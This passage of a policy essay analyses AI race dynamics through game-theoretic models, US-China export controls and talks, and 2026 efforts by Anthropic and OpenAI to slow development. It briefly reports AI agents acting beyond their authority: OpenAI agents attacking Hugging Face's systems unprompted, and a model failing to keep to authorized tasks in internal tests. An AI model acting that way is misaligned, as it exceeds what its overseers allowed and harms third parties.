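In that model, each state knows exactly how advanced its rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead compare races in which states have this knowledge with races in which they don't. In their version of the Armstrong race, luck matters less when decisiveness, *m*, is higher.

Two states that know they are exactly level show how luck affects safety. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, where *s* is the safety level both have chosen, so the expected gain is *mesε*/4. But the state would have won half the time anyway, and its technology is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/2. The gain equals the loss when

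*s* = 2/(*me*),

with a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9 and decisiveness is 5, each state chooses a safety of 0.44. If decisiveness is 50, each chooses only 0.04, because even a tiny advantage will probably win the race.

The next table compares these level races with races in which one state knows it is 0.5 ahead. Enmity is 0.9 throughout.

| Decisiveness | Risk if the states are level | Risk if one is 0.5 ahead |
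|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 41% |
| 50 | 96% | 51% |

Information therefore raises the risk when the states learn that they are evenly matched, especially in a decisive race, and lowers it when they learn that one is far ahead, because both can then be more careful. This is why the 2013 finding that public knowledge can be riskier than private knowledge holds only when luck matters little.

A race can also become more decisive as scientists learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments had much better estimates and could see that more money would produce a bomb sooner. Manhattan Project spending reached 0.4 percent of US GDP by 1944.

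AI could follow the same path. Today a country that falls slightly behind can copy published methods or train on its rival's outputs, which makes a small lead less decisive. If AI systems start doing most AI research, a small lead might grow quickly. Publishing exact comparisons of American and Chinese progress would then be more dangerous.

### Why a state might act even if it expects to lose

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger may not stop a race. Two states can each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost, *I*, and with probability π its AGI is safe and brings a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

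moving first = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

moving second = −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe harms both states equally, so the harm *D* cancels out when a state compares moving first with letting the other state move first. The state prefers to move first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose that AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and each state loses 200 in a catastrophe. Moving first brings an expected loss of 60, and moving second an expected loss of 100. A state therefore moves first, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI. It prefers moving first to moving second if the prize is worth more than 20, but it expects to be better off than if nobody had built AGI only if the prize is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region". If each state loses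 400 in a catastrophe instead, the region extends from 20 to 420.

States that trust themselves more than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, its expected loss from moving second rises from 100 to 120. This extra incentive, which Tan calls a "saviour premium", grows with the size of the catastrophe. A warning that AI is more dangerous than people thought could therefore speed up a race between two states that each think they are more careful than the other.

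This argument assumes that the rival is about to deploy AGI. If neither state deploys it, neither loses anything, which is better than both payoffs above. Let *p* be the chance that the rival deploys AGI if this state doesn't. Waiting then costs 100*p* on average, so the state should wait if *p* is below 60 percent. If a catastrophe costs 400, moving first costs 160 and waiting costs 200*p*, so the state should wait if *p* is below 80 percent. A larger catastrophe does make restraint more attractive if a state believes its rival might also hold back.

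Tan accepts that the situation is different before a race begins, and contrasts the paper with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research institute. In their model, states can cooperate if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan and the RAND researchers therefore disagree mainly about whether the United States and China have already passed the point at which each assumes the other will go ahead.

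Sharing the prize would also weaken the incentive to move first. In the example, the first state would wait as long as is best for both only if the second received about 48 percent of the prize. Tan also suggests requiring a developer to put up a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. That could work for a company, but the United States and China would have to agree on who held the deposit and who issued the certificate.

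### Export controls and the American lead

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. One aim, according to Stafford and colleagues, was to keep the Chinese military from using the chips to develop weapons. Another was to stay ahead of China. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States and bars companies that receive the money from building new factories in China for the most advanced chips.

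The controls had gaps. Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within the first limits, and could sell them there until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on such chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed.

The American lead has not clearly grown. Epoch AI puts the average lead since 2023 at seven months, and 80,000 Hours recently estimated it at six and a half. Chip controls may still have helped, because the lead might have shrunk without them. It may also have stayed short for reasons that chip controls can't affect. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be about twice as long if Chinese laboratories couldn't learn from American models and ideas.

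A longer lead might not make AI safer. In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. Suppose export controls lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 by convincing China that the United States wants to hold it back. The leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.375. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which could eventually shorten the lead.

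The United States also has to use the lead for safety. American laboratories have typically overtaken one another after about seven weeks, so none of them can spend seven months on testing, even though China is seven months behind. A longer lead over China gives the US government more time to slow them all down, but they will keep racing each other if it doesn't.

### The case for racing

The best-known argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which *Triple Risk* discusses at length. Aschenbrenner feared that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He argued that if the United States stayed well ahead, it could use part of its lead to work on safety at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

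Whether this is a good bet depends on how much racing adds to the danger and how bad a Chinese victory would be. In an example with invented numbers, if the United States races, it has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. If it slows down, these chances fall to 50 and 15 percent. Using the Armstrong payoffs, racing is better for the United States only if enmity is above about 0.53. If racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent instead of 30, enmity has to be above 0.82. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction could therefore support racing while accepting that it is very dangerous.

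*Triple Risk* questions several steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States reached superintelligence, and then either accept American rules or lose a confrontation without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The American government would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and the paper finds little sign of this in the Trump administration. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

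### The case against racing

The three risks in the title of *Triple Risk* are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. A country that provokes a race may not win it, especially against a more careless competitor.

Uncertainty about which country is stronger could lead to war. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily measure an AI system's military abilities, so both sides might expect to win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines or stop its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. But a government that wrongly feared losing its nuclear deterrent might still strike first in a crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

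*Triple Risk* is more cautious about the chance of a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI programme, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late and both countries have nuclear weapons. The danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very quickly.

Supporters of racing can reply that American restraint is useless if China keeps racing. This is a serious objection to slowing down unilaterally, but it applies less to safety research, which the United States can do and share without China's agreement. *Triple Risk* recommends sharing such research because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

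According to the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a small safety improvement could persuade both countries to use systems they would otherwise consider too dangerous. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially. This concern is weaker if both countries are already determined to use their most powerful systems, because better safety methods then reduce the risk directly.

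### Talks between the two governments

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The two governments planned their next exchange by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead.

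A channel for reporting AI incidents could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Regular talks could also give each government better evidence about whether the other is racing. That evidence could help if they face a coordination problem, but a government that wanted to win at any cost could use the same talks to learn how far ahead it was.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a possible bargain that goes further, in which the leading country shares some of its discoveries and the other agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. Many countries made a similar bargain when they gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. No court can enforce the bargain, so each side has to gain enough from it to keep its promise. When the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the countries is neither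 too small nor too large, probably because a close rival would rather try to win and a distant one has too little to offer. A gap of about seven months might be too small, especially if China expects to close it.

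## The laboratories' attempt to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately slowed some of their work and were asking for common rules, but outsiders could confirm very little of what they had done.

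### When rivals can stop without a government

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask what it would take for two competing firms to stop developing a dangerous technology. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The danger comes only from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms stop, and they can keep selling what they have already built. A firm that stops can't start again. If a disaster happens, both firms lose their profits permanently.

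A firm that is level with its rival carries on as long as its own progress raises its profits at a rate higher than the hazard rate. For example, if another year of work would permanently double its profits, it will carry on unless the chance of disaster in that year is above 50 percent.

This example uses invented numbers and continuous rates. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 10 percent a year. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points with each year of development. Both firms stop after six years, when the hazard reaches 30 percent a year and the chance that a disaster has already happened is 59 percent. Together, they would do best to stop after four years, when the hazard equals their joint gain of 20 percent a year and the chance of a disaster by then is 33 percent. They continue for another two years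 because each ignores how its progress lowers the other's profit.

The two firms can stop without an agreement because each sees immediately when the other stops. After six years, the hazard outweighs anything a firm could gain by going on alone, so a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and want to stop too.

### Slow news and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. To continue the example, suppose both firms have passed the six-year point, the hazard stays at 35 percent a year, and they discount future profits at 10 percent a year. The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm, in years of its current profit.

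| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both race until there is a disaster | 4.0 |
| It stops, and its rival notices immediately and stops too | 10.0 |
| It stops, and its rival takes a year on average to notice | 7.1 |
| It stops, and its rival takes five years | 4.0 |
| It stops, and its rival takes ten years | 3.1 |

If the news takes more than five years on average, neither firm wants to stop first. Both can then race forever, which makes a disaster certain. The critical delay is shorter when the firms have less to gain from stopping. If the hazard is 31 percent and a rival's progress costs a firm only 2 percent of its profit a year, a delay of one year is enough to keep either firm from stopping first.

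When news travels faster, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. They therefore go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information, though not by much if the delay is short.

Distrust makes stopping harder. Suppose a firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. The firm can stop now, or carry on until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If the rival will never stop, carrying on is worth 2.2 years of profit more than stopping, because the firm doesn't fall behind. If the rival has already stopped, carrying on costs the firm 1.4 years of profit when news of the stop takes five years on average to arrive, but only 0.4 when it takes one year. The firm should therefore stop now if it is at least 60 percent sure that its rival has stopped when the delay averages five years, but it has to be at least 83 percent sure when the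 delay averages one year.

Two firms that are 70 percent sure of each other could therefore both stop immediately if each took five years to find out whether the other had stopped. With a one-year delay, each would wait for the other, so more transparency can hurt when trust is moderate. Shortening the delay further can solve this problem, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

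Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, the firms always race until there is a disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### Advancing only as fast as safety does

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows firms to slow down without stopping and to speed up again later, as real laboratories can. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within the limit that safety research has reached. If the firm goes beyond that limit, there is danger, and a pause removes it only once safety research has caught up.

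In what the paper calls pacing, two evenly matched firms advance to the safety limit and then move only as fast as the limit does. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so cheating endangers both without giving the cheater a lasting lead.

Suppose progress affects profits as in the earlier example, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. By pacing, the two firms give up half their joint gain of 20 percent a year, so they are better off pacing than racing if the hazard from racing is equivalent to a constant rate of more than 10 percent a year.

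What the firms do depends on this hazard:

| Hazard from racing | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Low | Only race |
| Intermediate | Either race or pace |
| High | Pace, but not race |

These results assume that firms respond only to their current positions, not to how they reached them. In the intermediate region, the firms have a coordination problem, and whether they race or pace depends on what they expect each other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing possible in more cases, but racing can be an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. The model's firms care only about their own profits, and would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to the public.

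Slowing down together is harder when firms hide their best models. If rivals see a firm speed up, they respond at once. But if new models stay inside the firm for six months, a firm that secretly worked at full speed while its rival worked at half speed would be three months of full-speed work ahead before the rival knew. That is a large advantage among American laboratories, where the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

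### Calls for restraint, July to September 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which is more modest than asking for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the phrase on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he argued that an extra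 year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Laboratories would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

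Rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres. Neither man committed to slowing down in his reply.

Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it later called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had its own safety problems to fix, so these decisions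 are not evidence that it was responding to Anthropic.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of data, is the longest and most expensive stage of building it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic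 would extend it if this work wasn't good enough by January.

Anthropic also moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledges in his notes to the essay that these will make up for part of the delay.

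Amodei opposes a complete halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks careful developers can build it safely. He wants a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table, based mainly on Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, compares his proposals with what Anthropic already does.

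| | What Anthropic does | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Has begun to assess internal training and use | Assessment before training, internal use and release, and reports of serious incidents |
| Testing | Works with METR and government institutes | Tests by the government or licensed testers, with power to block dangerous models |
| Evaluators | Lets METR work inside the company | The same access at every frontier company |
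| Waiting period | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Pace | Delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks | No training or use above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards |

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, and would let a government agency set them. He has not suggested any values.

### What the waiting period would do

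The waiting period is meant to address the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human involvement, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it do so. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic can use the model for safety and security research during those days if it has checked that internal use is safe.

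The more a new model speeds up research, the more progress a laboratory loses by waiting to use it. If the model makes research 10 percent faster than the previous one did, going without it for 14 days loses about one day of progress, and going without it for 90 days loses about eight. If it doubles the speed of research, the losses rise to seven and 45 days. The rule would therefore barely slow a laboratory today, but would slow it a great deal if AI started to improve itself quickly. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

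Even a short delay gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly researchers can find a hidden fault, which nobody knows.

### OpenAI's answer

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI systems can become, and society could raise those limits as confidence in safety measures grew. Like Amodei, they think developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that they also wrote that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's delay with its own next flagship model.

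OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity falls smoothly as models get better, which makes it suitable for tracking progress. OpenAI has begun to publish its own scores.

But two companies can compare perplexities only if they test their models on the same text and divide it into tokens the same way. Perplexity also mostly measures what a model learns in pretraining. Later training can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI would use other tests too.

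The two companies disagree about who should enforce the limits. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI proposes standards that companies would agree on, and gives the government no particular role. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that OpenAI's post contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

### What the laboratories released meanwhile

The laboratories kept releasing new models despite this. Tech Trenches gives the dates of Anthropic's releases, Freedom Bunker gives the dates of Google's, and Mowshowitz mentions OpenAI's in *AI #196*.

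| Date in 2026 | Steps to slow down | New models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI's training pause and the White House accord | |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Four Gemini 4 models from Google |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors about its pretraining delay | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
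| November | | OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's reply | |

Google claims the last of its four models, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a test of AI programming agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei wants to limit.

These releases show that the companies kept competing for customers, but they are poor evidence about the pace of research in November, because companies finish training models some time before releasing them. If Anthropic's delay slows its progress, customers will notice only when the next generation of models arrives in 2027. Rivals also have difficulty noticing before then. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes this as the problem of hidden models.

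### Can anyone check a delay?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic could know whether the delay was real. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, won't see when pretraining starts, and can't check whether anyone follows the 14-day rule. Commenters under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) had the same worry. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that lying so publicly would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it.

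Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. In its October filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. Moving more than 100 people to safety work would also be expensive to do only for show. Neither fact is enough to determine how much slower Anthropic's progress will be.

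A pause is easier to verify than a delay. An inspector who can see what a company's computers are doing can confirm that no large training run is under way. To confirm a delay, the inspector also has to know when the run would otherwise have started, which depends on internal plans that the company can change.

Evaluators inside the laboratories could check both, and in September Amodei called placing them there the key step in verifying any promise about pace. They could confirm that a company had not begun a training run and still keep its training methods secret. But Mowshowitz thinks laboratories have not provided all the access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research. Evaluators who looked only for large pretraining runs could also miss progress from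 smaller experiments and later training.

The evaluators would also have to report to people outside the company. If they told only Anthropic's managers that Anthropic had kept its promise, OpenAI and Google would be no better informed.

### Would regulation protect the leading companies?

Some critics see the call for regulation as a way for the leading companies to keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also thinks Amodei pays too little attention to the officials who would have the power to block models. Tech Trenches adds that, after its stock market listing, Anthropic can easily afford testing, evaluators and a waiting period, while a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with much less money.

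Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by exempting smaller companies, but a newcomer would bear the burden as soon as it got close to the frontier. The waiting period might burden the leaders more than newcomers, since it would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, and a laboratory that is catching up may have no such models.

A rule that keeps out competitors may not harm safety, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a race with fewer firms can be safer. But customers would probably pay higher prices, and a few companies would have more power, so a government that limits entry for safety has more reason to control the companies that remain.

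The critics' strongest evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress and that leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the bill wasn't clearly better than no bill, because it would have replaced so much state law.

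An Anthropic policy official soon promised to revise the part about state law, and Amodei now says states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. The criticism may have changed his mind. But his essay contains no bill text, so Congress can't yet tell whether Anthropic would lobby for a law as strict as the one he describes.

### Would China wait?

Trump has argued for lighter regulation on the grounds that China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's answer is for the United States to slow China too, by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and doing more to prevent the theft and distillation of American models. A longer lead would give American laboratories more time to work on safety.

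Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China didn't slow down at all, a six-week delay by every American laboratory would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The United States could delay once or twice and stay ahead, but not every few months. The loss would probably be smaller, since Chinese laboratories learn from American models and would have less to copy.

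Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei does, because a company that can catch up by copying may not be able to advance the frontier on its own. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included China. In January, Amodei said he would prefer a slowdown that every competitor joined, but he now calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. These statements are compatible if he wants slower progress but not a complete stop.

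### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers would have to wait for better products, and a court might treat the agreement as illegal even if the companies' motive was safety. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

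The law allows a company to slow down by itself and to announce that it has. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that separate decisions may be enough if each laboratory can see what the others are doing. But an agreement would let the laboratories set a common date and define what counts as slowing down, which is hard to do through separate announcements.

A law requiring the same waiting period for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. Congress could also permit agreements that cover only safety and pace, with limits to prevent price-fixing.

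### Did anyone reciprocate?

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day. This was the easiest step to copy, because it slows a laboratory only slightly and the public can see whether evaluators publish reports.

It is harder to tell whether any laboratory slowed down in response to another. OpenAI paused in September to deal with its own safety problems, and Anthropic had chosen its delay by late October. Neither company made its decision conditional on the other's. OpenAI says it has taken a similar step with its next model, which is closer to reciprocity, but outsiders can't check this any better than they can check Anthropic's delay. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

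Google's releases don't prove that it refused to cooperate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind races to catch up even under pacing, and only the leader waits. Google may see itself as behind, but if every laboratory sees itself that way, none will wait.

The models also suggest that profit alone wouldn't make these companies stop. If even a small part of Anthropic's fourteenfold revenue growth came from having better AI models, a firm that followed the rule in *Racing to Ruin* would continue unless the hazard were enormous. The laboratories may have slowed down because their leaders care about the harm to everyone else, because they expect regulation, or because the delays cost them less than they claim.

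Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay, and six weeks is almost as long as the median lead among the top laboratories. If Anthropic slows down and its rivals don't, it could lose its place without making the world much safer. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

The next test comes in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. If it waits longer, Google and OpenAI will need a way to confirm the delay before they can safely do the same. So far, they have only Anthropic's word and whatever the evaluators are allowed to publish.
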